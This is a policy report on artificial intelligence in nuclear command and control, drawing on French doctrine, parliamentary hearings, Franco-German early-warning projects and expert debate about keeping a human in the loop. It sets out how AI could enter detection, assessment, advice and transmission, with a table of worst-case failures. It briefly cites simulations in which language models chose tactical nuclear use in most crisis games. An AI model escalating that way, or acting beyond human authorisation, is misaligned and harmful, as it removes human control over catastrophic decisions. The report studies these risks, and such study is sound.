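# AI and nuclear command and control: French and European debates on human control

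## How France and its allies control nuclear weapons, and where AI could enter

France and Britain, Western Europe's two nuclear powers, have each promised to keep any use of their nuclear weapons under human control. On 1 December 2025, both voted against a United Nations resolution demanding human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that contain artificial intelligence (AI). The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the French and British promise, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

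Two governments rejected a demand to do something they say they already do. Whether that is a contradiction depends partly on what human control must cover. A head of state may make the final decision personally but still depend on software to learn of an attack, assess it, and contact the submarine that would retaliate.

### The stages of a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform the decision-maker, and send and carry out an order concerning nuclear weapons. Its work has six stages. Satellites and radars detect missiles in flight. Officers use the sensor data to assess whether the attack is real, which state launched it, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Detection and assessment during an attack are together called early warning. Advisers then present the situation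 and the options, and the head of state decides. Communications staff transmit the order in a form that crews can authenticate, and the crews carry it out.

Nuclear command systems must work even in an extreme crisis. Rocha (2024), in *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)*, a paper from the University of Lyon, names three requirements: someone with authority must always be in command, messages must have more than one route, and the installations must be resilient. The paper opens with a human lapse in January 2024, when the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, who has a place in the American nuclear chain, went into hospital and did not tell the White House until two days later. Rocha also describes a technical danger: some nuclear powers send conventional and nuclear messages through the same satellites, so an enemy who attacks a satellite to win a conventional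 battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

Discussions of human control distinguish three positions. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot take a given action unless a person authorises it, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts unsupervised. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition of the first position from a 2012 US Department of Defense text about weapons that engage specific targets. For a drone or a gun turret, it is obvious which action the definition refers to. Nuclear command and control involves dozens of actions, and the human position can differ for each. For example, an officer might be on the loop when a warning computer raises the alarm, while a president remains in the loop for the launch.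 The Arms Control Association notes that, as of July 2026, states had not agreed on any definitions, limits or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

### Three kinds of software

Like "control", "AI" is a loose term. In its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, includes abilities as different as interpreting images, generating language and learning to guide machines through multi-step tasks. For nuclear systems, it helps to classify software by how it produces an output, because different methods tend to make different errors.

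Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. For example, a nuclear warning computer could sound an alarm whenever a satellite's infrared sensor records a signal above a set brightness for a set number of seconds. Engineers can inspect every rule, but the rules can fail in situations they did not foresee, such as when a natural source of heat or light meets the threshold.

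In machine learning, the program derives its own rule from examples. Engineers might train a classifier on recordings of missile tests and space launches to estimate the probability that a new heat signature comes from a missile. Such a program can pick up patterns that no engineer would have written down, but it is hard to inspect. Its examples of an attack also have to come from tests and simulations, since no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place.

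A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on vast quantities of text to produce new text. In a crisis, a president's staff might use one to condense several hundred intelligence reports into two pages. Its errors can read as well as its correct statements, which makes them hard for a tired adviser to spot. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

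These examples are illustrations, and there is little public evidence about real European systems. In a 2023 review for the European Leadership Network, *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Héloïse Fayet found no official French document that dealt directly with AI in NC3. The most likely current use that Fayet identified is in maintaining warheads, where AI would have no part in the decision to fire them. France stopped nuclear testing in 1996 and now certifies its warheads by calculation and laboratory experiment, in a programme called Simulation, which Fayet thought probably uses AI tools.

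### Who can give the order

In France, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the defence ministry's June 2026 brochure, this authority is legitimate because voters elect the president directly. The president also sets the doctrine and the size of the forces, and can raise or lower their alert level openly or in secret.

The prime minister supports the president through what the defence code calls *contrôle gouvernemental* (government control). The prime minister must assure the president that the nuclear forces are protected, that nobody can use them except as the president has directed, and that only the president can give the final order. The prime minister is therefore responsible for these safeguards but cannot veto the use of nuclear weapons. Any AI in the French chain would presumably have to pass the same checks,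 though the ministry does not discuss this.

Two forces would carry out the order. Four submarines based at Île Longue in Brittany carry M51 ballistic missiles with a range of about 10,000 km, and at least one submarine is always at sea. The air force flies Rafale fighters that can carry a nuclear cruise missile, the ASMPA-R, and on the president's order the navy can do the same from the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*. The president can recall a nuclear air raid at any point before giving the order to engage, but cannot recall a ballistic missile once it is launched. The way the order is transmitted is one of the least visible parts of the system. *French nuclear weapons*, a 2025 survey of the arsenal, lists command, control and communications among the subjects on which public information is much scarcer than for the United States or Britain.

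Britain's only nuclear weapons are the Trident missiles aboard four submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Unlike France, Britain assigns its nuclear forces to the defence of NATO and takes part in the alliance's nuclear planning, but the prime minister alone still decides whether to use them.

The third European arrangement concerns American weapons. By long-standing public estimates, which NATO does not confirm, the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. American personnel guard them in peacetime. In war, some host states' aircraft could deliver them, but only after NATO's Nuclear Planning Group approved the mission and the US president authorised it. A host government can refuse to let its pilots fly but cannot order a strike. Human control of the weapons in these countries depends first on American procedures and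 software. The United States has also promised to keep a human in the loop, and the Arms Control Association records that the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026.

### French doctrine and the pressure to automate

Under French doctrine, nuclear weapons serve only to deter any state from attacking France's vital interests. The Ministère des Armées calls this posture strictly defensive and limits nuclear use to extreme circumstances of self-defence. Successive presidents have declined to say exactly what the vital interests are, so that an adversary cannot work out how far it can safely go. This ambiguity limits what could be automated, though French officials seldom say so. Software can apply a threshold only if somebody has set one, and France deliberately leaves its threshold to the president's judgement at the time.

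France also rejects nuclear war-fighting, meaning the use of nuclear weapons to win battles or to answer an enemy step by step. In his speech at Île Longue on 2 March 2026 (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*), President Macron again ruled out a graduated nuclear response and any return to tactical weapons, which France gave up after François Mitterrand became president. A military that planned to fight a long nuclear exchange would have reason to automate the work of finding targets and assigning weapons to them hour after hour, but French plans leave much less room for such automation.

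French doctrine includes one step short of full retaliation. If an adversary misjudged French vital interests and attacked them, the president could order a nuclear warning, a single strike that would never be repeated, to show that the conflict had changed in nature and to restore deterrence. The warning is optional. It could well come after days or weeks of conventional war, without any missile alarm, and the president would then rely above all on intelligence about what the enemy intended. A decision-support system (software that filters information, assesses a situation or ranks options for a person who decides) might influence that decision more than a faster radar would.

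The warning is backed by the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack. The second strike bears most directly on AI because it changes how much time the president has. A state that plans to launch on warning must fire after it detects an attack but before the missiles land. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine close to its target may need far less. Detection, assessment, advice, decision, transmission and launch all have to fit into that time. Every minute that software saves in the early stages gives the person deciding another minute, so the state has a standing reason to automate them. The pressure is greatest with missiles in fixed silos, because the enemy knows where they are and the leader has to use them or lose them. France had 18 such missiles on the plateau d'Albion in Provence until Jacques Chirac decided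 to dismantle them in 1996.

A president with a submarine hidden at sea can wait to see whether a suspected attack is real, because the submarine can still fire the next day. Identifying the attacker correctly therefore matters more than responding quickly. By contrast, Fayet wrote in 2023 that nuclear states that do not trust their second-strike capability could invest heavily in AI detection and prepare to launch as soon as an AI-backed assessment indicated an attack.

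The argument is sound but covers only part of the French force. Aircraft on the ground are vulnerable, and Esprit défense's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), an article in the ministry's own magazine, says the air force might have only minutes to get them off the runway before an attack. That is a reason for fast warning, although taking off does not commit France to a strike. A second strike also requires a surviving leader and a working link to the submarine. If French officials came to doubt either, or to doubt that the submarines could stay hidden, they would again be under pressure to decide quickly. Defence against conventional missiles has to work within minutes whatever the nuclear doctrine, and its sensors could also inform a nuclear decision.

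### What changed on 2 March 2026

In his speech at Île Longue, Macron announced a larger arsenal, whose size France will no longer publish, and a policy called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the policy's aim as giving France's partners a greater stake in deterrence while France retains command and control. Macron named eight countries: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. By June the ministry's brochure had added Norway.

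Partners can join French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with their own conventional forces and, in a crisis, receive French strategic aircraft on their territory. Dispersing the aircraft across Europe would make them harder to destroy. In return, Macron asked partners to help build up conventional capabilities that Europe lacks: early warning, air and missile defence, and long-range strike.

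The French president keeps control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, including its planning and execution. France alone will define its vital interests and decide on a nuclear warning. Macron offered allies no guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear use. The policy does not rule out sending a Rafale with its nuclear missile to an ally, but France would not permanently store nuclear weapons there or delegate command, Fayet (2026) writes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, correcting newspaper reports of a plan to station French nuclear weapons abroad.

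Macron's speech does not mention AI. *Esprit défense* describes "a single human will" standing between threat and response, as opposed to a decision made by committee, shared with allies or subject to veto. The French insistence on one human decision-maker grew out of a concern for sovereignty, and it barely addresses the machines that inform that person.

Forward deterrence may add to those machines. France and Germany are planning a shared early-warning system, JEWEL, with satellites and ground radars. The defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told *Esprit défense* that it would need a command centre to gather the observations, analyse the data and pass the alert to all the partners' decision centres. The project has barely begun, as Fayet points out, and its stated purpose is defence against conventional missiles. If it is built and French nuclear commanders also use its data, the first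 two stages of a French nuclear decision will depend partly on sensors and software shared with other countries, though the fourth will remain entirely with the president.

### Where AI could enter

French military thinking already covers most of the ways AI could go wrong. Fayet lists the risks that official documents attach to automated systems in general: hacking and deception, jamming, faulty programming, operators who misunderstand the system, and commanders who lose their critical sense. One French text that Fayet quotes expresses more concern about commanders trusting an algorithm too much because it has so often been right than about machines displacing commanders. In a nuclear chain, that concern applies mainly before the decision, when a person may approve every step and still be acting on false information. After the decision, the greater danger is that crews receive the order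 wrongly or not at all.

The table sets out possible uses, whether or not any state has adopted them.

| Stage | Possible use of AI | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A classifier searches satellite and radar data for missile launches | It reports a massive attack that is not happening |
| Assess | Software combines data from many sensors and estimates who fired, how many missiles and at what | It blames the wrong nuclear power |
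| Advise | A language model condenses intelligence; other software ranks the options | The president orders a strike on the strength of a convincing but false account |
| Decide | A system authorises nuclear use by itself | A nuclear war begins that no person chose |
| Transmit | Software detects forged messages and reroutes traffic around damaged links | Crews receive a false order that passes as genuine |
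| Execute | Software plans aircraft routes, steers missiles and diagnoses faults | A weapon is launched without an order, or strikes a target the president did not choose |

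## What French officials, officers and researchers have said about AI and deterrence

Fayet's 2023 review of French views on AI and nuclear weapons was one of four that the European Leadership Network commissioned. The others covered Britain, Russia and China. Fayet, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) and a former defence ministry analyst, read official strategies, doctrines and speeches, studies by Ifri and the Paris think tank Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), and articles that officers had written during their higher training. The official texts discussed neither AI in NC3 nor the broader links between AI and nuclear strategy, and only a few of the academic and think-tank papers took up either subject. English-speaking scholars had by then written books on the subject, such as James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb*, but Fayet found no French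 equivalent. Most French officials who worked on deterrence considered AI a non-subject.

French authors were more willing to discuss AI in other countries' forces. In 2018 the armed forces' doctrine centre warned that adversaries had, or would soon have, armed automated systems, and that France risked falling badly behind if it did not gain similar advantages from AI. French writers on Russia thought the country might use autonomous systems to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and would not let ethical debate slow it down, even over nuclear forces.

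Fayet said, bluntly by her own account, that people in the French debate avoided the subject either because AI in nuclear command was so dangerous that merely talking about it could provoke a catastrophe, or because nuclear command was so sensitive that nobody would ever put AI in it. The second reason assumes that France would bring AI into nuclear command through a single deliberate decision. But a ministry could do it gradually without one, for instance by buying better software to sort satellite data for all its forces.

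### Why officials said so little

Fayet attributed the silence partly to the small number of French specialists. The same institutions were still supplying the experts in 2026. Benjamin Hautecouverture of the FRS, whom Fayet had named as one of the most prolific French authors on AI and deterrence, was a witness at a hearing on rearmament held by the foreign affairs committee of the lower house of parliament on 18 February (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2026). His FRS colleague Emmanuelle Maitre appeared before the defence committee on 1 April with Olivier Zajec, who directs a strategy institute at the University of Lyon 3 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026).

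French deterrence now gets far more attention. Zajec, who had built an index of media and think-tank coverage of presidential nuclear speeches since 2006, told the committee that Macron's March 2026 speech had drawn a much larger and longer-lasting response than any before it. But neither expert mentioned AI in an opening statement that day, and only one of the nine deputies who asked questions raised it. A shortage of specialists explains the lack of French books better than it explains official silence. The defence ministry had people writing about AI and people writing about nuclear weapons, but it did not publicly connect the two subjects.

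Another of Fayet's explanations was that the French considered AI too immature to treat seriously in research or doctrine. That is no longer true of conventional forces. In *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, Thierry (2026) interviewed Alain Droniou of Amiad, the defence ministry's AI agency, about projects that include a command-and-control system called Arcadia. The ministry also has a partnership with the French company Mistral, whose models help to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic combat unit called Pendragon. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) writes in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, an article for Ifri's journal, that the army is due to receive the unit from the summer of 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones.

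Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, reported that President Macron devoted an entire defence council, his meeting with senior ministers and security chiefs, to AI on 14 October 2026 and ranked it with nuclear and space matters. The fullest account of the agenda is second-hand. Балакирев (2026), in *Макрон созвал совет по нацбезопасности из-за ИИ*, a report for Russian state television, relays *Le Figaro*, which cited the French presidency. By that account, the council was to examine the challenges that AI raises and set French priorities at home and in Europe, and the presidency had planned it months earlier, not in response to recent cyberattacks on France. Nothing in the agenda concerns AI inside the nuclear forces. Ranking AI with nuclear weapons is a statement about its importance, and Fayet had warned in 2023 that people who understood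 neither subject well were drawing dubious comparisons between them.

AI's immaturity may still be a good reason to keep it out of nuclear command, where an error does far more harm than one in a draft contract. But it no longer explains why the government does not state its policy on this.

Fayet also described a conservative debate, in which talking about AI would reduce the "purity" of nuclear deterrence. The April hearing supports this explanation. Zajec told deputies that the French had long discussed their deterrent in a very small circle that mostly talked to itself, and that some research centres treated official nuclear decisions with prudent reverence. Maitre said that for a long time France's most senior commanders did not state publicly that deterrence needed strong conventional forces. They feared that preparing openly for a major conventional war would suggest that nuclear weapons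 might fail to prevent one. She called this silence partly deliberate. That changed as Ukraine struck Russian territory and Iran struck Israel, which showed that a nuclear-armed state could come under heavy conventional attack. Maitre did not extend the point to AI, but a similar fear would explain much of the reluctance to discuss it, since an official who admits that software might mislead the president is also admitting a weakness in the deterrent.

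The last explanation is secrecy. The president and the president's personal military chief of staff are responsible for nuclear strategy. The doctrine centre that wrote the 2018 paper has no direct link with the nuclear staff, so it could hardly have published anything on nuclear command. Nothing since has weakened this explanation. Both hearings in 2026 were open to the press, and nobody responsible for nuclear command testified at either. The only serving government official among the five witnesses, Catherine Calothy, came from the foreign ministry. Secrecy is a sound reason to withhold details of equipment and procedure, which would help an attacker, but a weaker reason to withhold principles. In 2022 France joined the United States and Britain in promising human control over nuclear decisions, without revealing any technical details.

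### Whether AI could weaken French deterrence

Fayet reports that, officially, AI is not a concern for the credibility of the French deterrent, because French doctrine does not require France to react faster than its enemy. Emmanuel Chiva, then in charge of arms procurement, took the same position in parliament on other states' use of AI in early warning. Officials also distinguish strategic tasks such as nuclear deterrence, which humans must carry out, from tasks in which AI can help. They regularly cite the robustness of the chain of command and *contrôle gouvernemental*, both of which require human supervision.

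This argument is about credibility, which depends on what an adversary believes France can and will do. Safety is a separate matter, because an adversary might be entirely convinced that French submarines would retaliate even while faulty French software was giving the president wrong information about who had attacked. The distinction between strategic tasks and the rest is also less clear in practice. Fayet notes that a nuclear air raid has to get past enemy fighters and missile batteries with largely the same tactics and equipment as a conventional raid. None of the autonomous systems that France was developing in 2023 would carry nuclear weapons, but some could escort the aircraft that do, and underwater drones could clear the channel that the submarines use to leave Brest. AI could thus become part of a nuclear mission even if officials kept it out of everything they label "nuclear".

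General Pierre Réal, who wrote about AI while in higher training and opposed rejecting it outright, saw another way it could affect French credibility. An adversary might boast about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. If French leaders could not tell how much the adversary had delegated to machines, they might hold back for fear of provoking an unstable system. This problem seems especially serious for the nuclear warning, which relies on a person on the other side understanding the signal and stopping. A president would have less reason to order one if a machine might respond.

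In a 2019 article for the FRS, which Fayet quotes at length, Hautecouverture defined strategic stability in the strict sense as nuclear powers' conviction that their adversaries cannot defeat their deterrent. He argued that the question was therefore whether particular uses of AI encourage a state to use nuclear weapons first, or to enlarge or diversify its arsenal. He thought the answer was disputed, although the literature described more risks than opportunities.

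One can look for evidence on his question, starting with the arsenal increase that Macron announced in March 2026 after more than three decades of cuts or stability. Maitre gave the Assemblée nationale three possible reasons for the increase, none of which was AI: the need to deter several adversaries at once, the prospect of better missile defences, and the wish to send a message to rivals and allies. This is weak evidence, since a government may not disclose all its reasons, but nothing public suggests that AI has so far driven the growth of the French arsenal.

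Hautecouverture was fairly reassuring about the established nuclear powers. Their first concern is to avoid creating vulnerabilities or making weapons less reliable, so they have kept to robust, proven systems. He worried more about safety culture in the newer nuclear states of India, Pakistan and North Korea. In February 2026 he told the Assemblée nationale that no autonomous strategic system existed anywhere. He said French and British systems were extremely orthodox, and that weapons engineers had an almost visceral distrust of autonomous technology and the risks it could pose to the credibility of deterrence.

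This is the most specific public testimony on French practice in either hearing, though it comes from a researcher rather than one of the engineers. The engineers' caution is only a habit, and a later generation may not share it. They distrust autonomy, but they might not distrust a program that only ranks options for a president and takes no action itself. Caution affected how states automated in the past, but it did not stop them. In Hautecouverture's own account of nuclear history, the need for a reliable second strike led states to build more sophisticated detection, warning and command systems, and launch-on-warning postures made some automation necessary.

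Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire, a French disarmament group close to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), regretted that an Ifri report on the military uses of AI had left out nuclear deterrence. Fayet added that a lack of debate on this subject can look like an attempt to hide the danger of nuclear weapons, and that this discredits French analysis of military AI as well. This stronger criticism is her own interpretation, and she does not quote a campaigner who makes it.

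Defenders of the silence can reasonably reply that the omission the group complained about was a think tank's, so it doesn't show what the state was concealing, and that a government has honest reasons not to describe how it transmits nuclear orders. But the same secrecy prevents officials from proving that there is nothing to worry about. Fayet objected on practical grounds. She thought such a "prudish" approach would harm France in the long run, because the country would understand neither its allies nor its adversaries on the subject. She recommended funding scholarships and a university chair, and bringing computer scientists together with nuclear specialists.

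### French rules for military AI

France has published rules for AI in its armed forces. Fayet lists three principles. The forces must respect international law, including the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. They must maintain sufficient human control. Command responsibility must be permanent, meaning that a commander always answers for what an automated system does.

The French government has also said that it will not develop lethal autonomous weapons systems, which it defines as machines that would decide to kill entirely by themselves, beyond any human control. This narrow definition excludes weapons that find their own way to a target or pick out possible targets for a person to approve. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes the Pendragon robots as able to carry out missions with complete autonomy. Whether they are compatible with the French promise depends on who or what would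 authorise them to fire.

The 2018 doctrine paper and a 2019 report by the ministry's AI task force describe what "sufficient" human control involves. Software may propose options in order of priority, but the commander stays in the loop when a decision is needed. Engineers must program each automated system with rules for how it operates, how it is used, when it may engage, and how it may adapt to its surroundings. Users must remain able to criticise the machine's proposals, and the armed forces must check that ability both when designing the system and when training its users. The forces should also keep a minimum ability to operate without AI as a last resort.

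The doctrine also addresses errors that pass from one program to another. If nobody checks the first program's output before the second uses it, a commander may have great difficulty finding the mistake. The doctrine's remedy is to keep examining the options critically, but only "as long as the pace of operations allows". A missile alert might leave very little time for this, so the exception could apply just when an error would do the most harm.

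No text in Fayet's review applies these rules to the nuclear forces, and the documents hardly use the word "nuclear". Fayet expects nuclear strategy to meet the same problems, with tighter restrictions on data, but this is her own inference. Réal wrote that French doctrine could not accept an AI that ran an entire nuclear mission unsupervised, which rules out only the most extreme case. The promise France made with the United States and the United Kingdom in 2022 covers nuclear weapons, but it comes from diplomacy and not from the military's rules for AI.

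French officials have since restated the general principle without extending it. At the February 2026 hearing, the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich accused France of ambiguity for defending human control over lethal decisions while developing ever more autonomous technology, and asked whether it would support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Calothy told the Assemblée nationale that she saw no ambiguity. She said France wanted to reconcile humanitarian law with its own security, and would not give up important technology alone in the hope that hostile states would follow. She said it promoted a "human in the loop" policy, under which a human would always make the final decision, but she did not commit France to a treaty. The exchange was about autonomous weapons, and neither speaker mentioned nuclear command. Another deputy, Dominique Voynet, asked which international forums could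 still produce rules for new military technologies, including AI, but no witness addressed that part of her question.

The government also revised its National Strategic Review in 2025. The first objective in the 2022 edition was a robust and credible nuclear deterrent, and Fayet found nothing in that edition about AI in nuclear command. Calothy referred deputies to the 2025 edition for France's needs and objectives in armaments, space, cyber operations and national resilience, but did not mention AI when describing it.

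### The debate in 2026

The most direct public exchange on AI and nuclear decisions took place at the April hearing. Frank Giletti, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement national, opened it by saying that the French paid too little attention to China's growing power and its gradual use of AI in strategic systems. He argued that deterrence depends on rationality, political responsibility and certainty that someone will remain in control of the final decision. He asked whether a faster and more opaque chain of command would strengthen deterrence or destabilise it.

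Maitre answered that several states had promised to keep human control and to refuse full automation of the decision to use nuclear weapons. She told the Assemblée nationale that nobody can verify these promises, but that she still saw a strong will to set a norm. She gave weight to the joint statement by the United States and China under President Biden because China usually resists any form of arms control. She also questioned the focus of research on AI and nuclear weapons, nearly all of which concerns the final decision, although few governments seriously consider handing that decision to AI. AI has many other applications in nuclear operations, often technical and hard to see, and Maitre suggested that these might raise more concrete and immediate problems. She gave no examples and did not describe any French system.

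Maitre's argument exposes a weakness in the official position. French officials say that a human will decide, but hardly anyone proposes otherwise. She raises a harder question for them about the technical uses of AI that nobody has promised to limit.

Zajec looked at an earlier stage, the way a crisis develops. He preferred the American researcher Rebecca Hersman's idea of "wormhole escalation" to the older image of nuclear escalation as a ladder, which he traced to the American theorist Herman Kahn. In Hersman's account, AI, cyber operations and new forms of communication can suddenly connect areas of conflict that used to be separate, so that a crisis jumps several steps at once. One side might, for example, mistake a technical or cyber signal for a hostile act. Zajec also asked how to prevent powerful tools from "pre-structuring" decisions before anyone has judged the adversary's intentions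 and the political consequences. He proposed mostly diplomatic remedies: clearer signals, reliable channels, and better knowledge of both adversaries and partners. These would help leaders who doubt their software's output more than leaders who have no reason to doubt it.

In September 2026 de Roucy-Rochegonde imagined a conventional war between two great powers equally well equipped with AI. One side's system would detect a move and respond, the other's would treat the response as a threat, and each cycle would leave less time to calm things down. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had several days to write to each other, hesitate and retreat. In future, leaders might have minutes or even seconds, and the side that stopped to consult a human would put itself at a disadvantage. She also cited simulations by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which language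 models played 21 nuclear crisis games and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them.

De Roucy-Rochegonde does not discuss French nuclear forces. Their submarines would weaken part of her argument because they would give the president time to wait. But a conventional war before the nuclear decision could still move at the speed she describes, and the president would then face a situation that machines had done much to create. Fayet had reached a related conclusion in 2023, writing that the French saw the speed of operations, more than AI itself, as the source of instability.

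De Roucy-Rochegonde also warns that the human in the loop may keep only "residual" control, in practice little more than a veto. Her evidence comes from officers who approved targets in Gaza, some of whom had only tens of seconds for each one. Under time pressure, and unable to see the reasons for the system's recommendations, they tended to accept them. A French president deciding on a nuclear strike would probably have more time and more advisers. But the officers handled many targets and could learn from the system's mistakes, while a president would have no earlier nuclear decisions to help them judge when to distrust the software.

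## AI in early warning: time gained and false alarms

In a missile attack, a president would depend first on the software that reports the missiles. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) draws on confidential discussions among experts from France, Britain, the United States, Russia and China, and concludes that all five states see value in using AI to detect threats early.

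### From launch to alert

A ballistic missile is easiest to spot while its engine burns, which for a long-range missile lasts three to five minutes. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, stay above the same part of the Earth, and their infrared sensors can detect the heat of the exhaust within about a minute of launch, once the missile has cleared any thick cloud. The sensors also detect forest fires, gas flares, explosions and sunlight glinting off clouds. A machine-learning classifier could help to distinguish launches from these other sources by learning how a missile's exhaust brightens, moves and fades, and could match the pattern to a type of missile. The amount of sensor data keeps growing, and in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) expects AI to speed up the vetting of possible launches before anyone informs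 military and political leaders.

Ground radars detect the missile later, when it rises above their horizon, and measure its position and speed. Once the engine has stopped, gravity determines most of the remaining flight, so a computer can work out the landing point with ordinary mechanics. Machine learning adds little to that calculation, but it could do more to separate warheads from decoys, spent rocket stages and debris.

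Software then matches each infrared signal with the radar track of the same missile. According to The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), American satellites and radars can together establish a missile's type, size, speed, peak height and landing point. Machine learning could help when readings conflict or hundreds of objects are in flight, and could estimate what kind of attack is under way.

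Officers assess the result. The Star reports that American computers can send out some launch notices automatically, such as those for short-range missiles that threaten neither the United States nor its allies. A long-range missile or a direct threat requires human analysis and a human decision. AI could help the officers by finding similar past launches or signs of preparation in earlier satellite images. The officers then brief the political leaders, and a language model could draft the briefing.

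An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but officers and political leaders have little of that time to respond. Fayet estimated in 2023 that officers would have a few minutes at best to assess a launch, present options to the political leaders and set the chosen response in motion. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Europe could have less time than the United States. According to Euromaidan Press' *Europe abandoned at least three projects that could track Russia's Oreshnik* (2026), Russia has stationed its medium-range Oreshnik missile in Belarus, within range of most European capitals. A simple ballistic calculation suggests that a missile fired from there would reach Paris in a little over ten minutes.

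AI could shorten only the part of this process in which officers spend minutes comparing displays, questioning the staff at sensor sites and preparing the briefing. Software cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon, and computers already calculate the trajectory in seconds.

### What Europe has

When Fayet wrote in 2023, France had no early-warning system, and its nuclear forces did not rely on an advanced network of sensors. France had begun an experimental early-warning project called SPIRALE in the 1990s. In 2009 it put two small satellites into orbit to record the natural infrared background against which a missile's exhaust must be detected, but no operational system followed. Euromaidan Press, reporting on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, lists two other European efforts that have not produced a working system: TWISTER, a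 European Union project of 2019, and ERNST, a German satellite that remains a technology demonstrator.

Europe therefore depends on American infrared satellites. Britain has a large warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which can track hundreds of objects up to 5,600 km away. The Royal Air Force operates it, but it is part of the American warning network.

France and Germany began to address this dependence on 15 October 2025, when their defence ministers signed a letter of intent for JEWEL, a shared early-warning project. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *JEWEL*, each country would launch one or two geostationary satellites, and a common interface would let their national systems exchange data in real time. The ministers aimed for a first capability by the early 2030s. Ground radars and linked command centres would follow, and other European states could join. The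 system would at first complement American warning and contribute to NATO's missile defence. The ministry adds that early warning helps establish who is responsible for an attack, which could matter more for French nuclear deterrence than the minutes gained.

The ministry does not mention AI in its account of JEWEL. It says the command system should process data in real time, analyse threats and issue rapid alerts, all of which is possible with or without machine learning. The closest thing to a role for AI is in ODIN'S EYE, a project supported by the European Defence Fund that is studying the overall architecture into which JEWEL would fit. According to Forecast International's *JEWEL and Odin's Eye Signal Europe's Push for Space-Based Strategic Independence* (2025), the project's members are developing infrared sensors and data-fusion technology. Data fusion can also use hand-written rules,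 so this does not establish that they are using AI.

By late 2026 the German part had moved closest to a contract. The Polish research centre OSW reported in *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026) that France and Germany had reaffirmed JEWEL in July, along with a plan to launch German satellites on French rockets. In November the German finance ministry proposed roughly €3 billion in additional spending commitments up to 2040. The defence journalist Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr plant drei Milliarden Euro für Satelliten-gestütztes Raketenwarnsystem*, treats this as the current price of Germany's Satellite Based Missile Detection programme. According to the budget note, the increase also covers launch services and a network of space sensors, so the warning satellites may account for only part of it.

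A week later, Karaiosifidis (2026), in the Greek aviation magazine *Ptisi*, relayed a report by the German outlet *Hartpunkt* that negotiations over two geostationary satellites were practically complete. Airbus would lead, with the German company OHB as subcontractor, and the parliamentary budget committee was due to receive the contract in December. If the committee approved it without delay, the satellites might provide a first capability in 2029 or 2030, an estimate based on the usual three to four years of construction. The German government has not announced a timetable. The two satellites match Germany's promised contribution to JEWEL.

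This spending stems from doubt about American help. *European Autonomy in Space*, a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), assesses whether Europe needs a capability of its own by how far it depends on the United States and how badly it would suffer if American support stopped. Missile warning scores high on both. Wiegold notes that it is still unclear whether the United States temporarily denied Ukraine data on Russian missile launches in October 2026.

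### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

Vincent Boulanin, a French researcher who coordinated a SIPRI report on AI and nuclear weapons, said in an interview that speed of reaction is crucial in a nuclear crisis. He argued that algorithms that analyse large amounts of data quickly could give political leaders more time to decide. General Réal agreed that any help from AI in analysing the situation and presenting it to the authorities would be welcome. Fayet, who quotes both men, says the time saved could improve stability.

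Suppose that a missile will land 30 minutes after launch and that a leader must give any order by minute 25 for it to take effect before impact. If officers can brief the leader at minute 12, the leader has 13 minutes to decide. AI that lets them brief the leader at minute 9 would increase that to 16 minutes.

Réal also expected AI to save time on dialogue and even, in Fayet's translation, on "requests for clarification from the other side". That is a strange place to save time, because a call to the adversary's capital may be the quickest way to expose a false alarm. The extra minutes would be most useful if leaders spent them on such a call.

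Commanders may use the time AI saves to decide faster, rather than leave it to the leader. Fayet reports that the French armed forces, like others, regard reacting faster than the enemy as critical to success, an idea they take from the American air force colonel John Boyd. She also quotes a French doctrine that expects AI to shorten the decision-making cycle further by 2040. The text concerns conventional command, but it shows that officers intend to use faster analysis to make faster decisions. Nuclear commanders could plan differently, since they have much more to lose from a hasty decision, but they would have to write the extra deliberation into their procedures.

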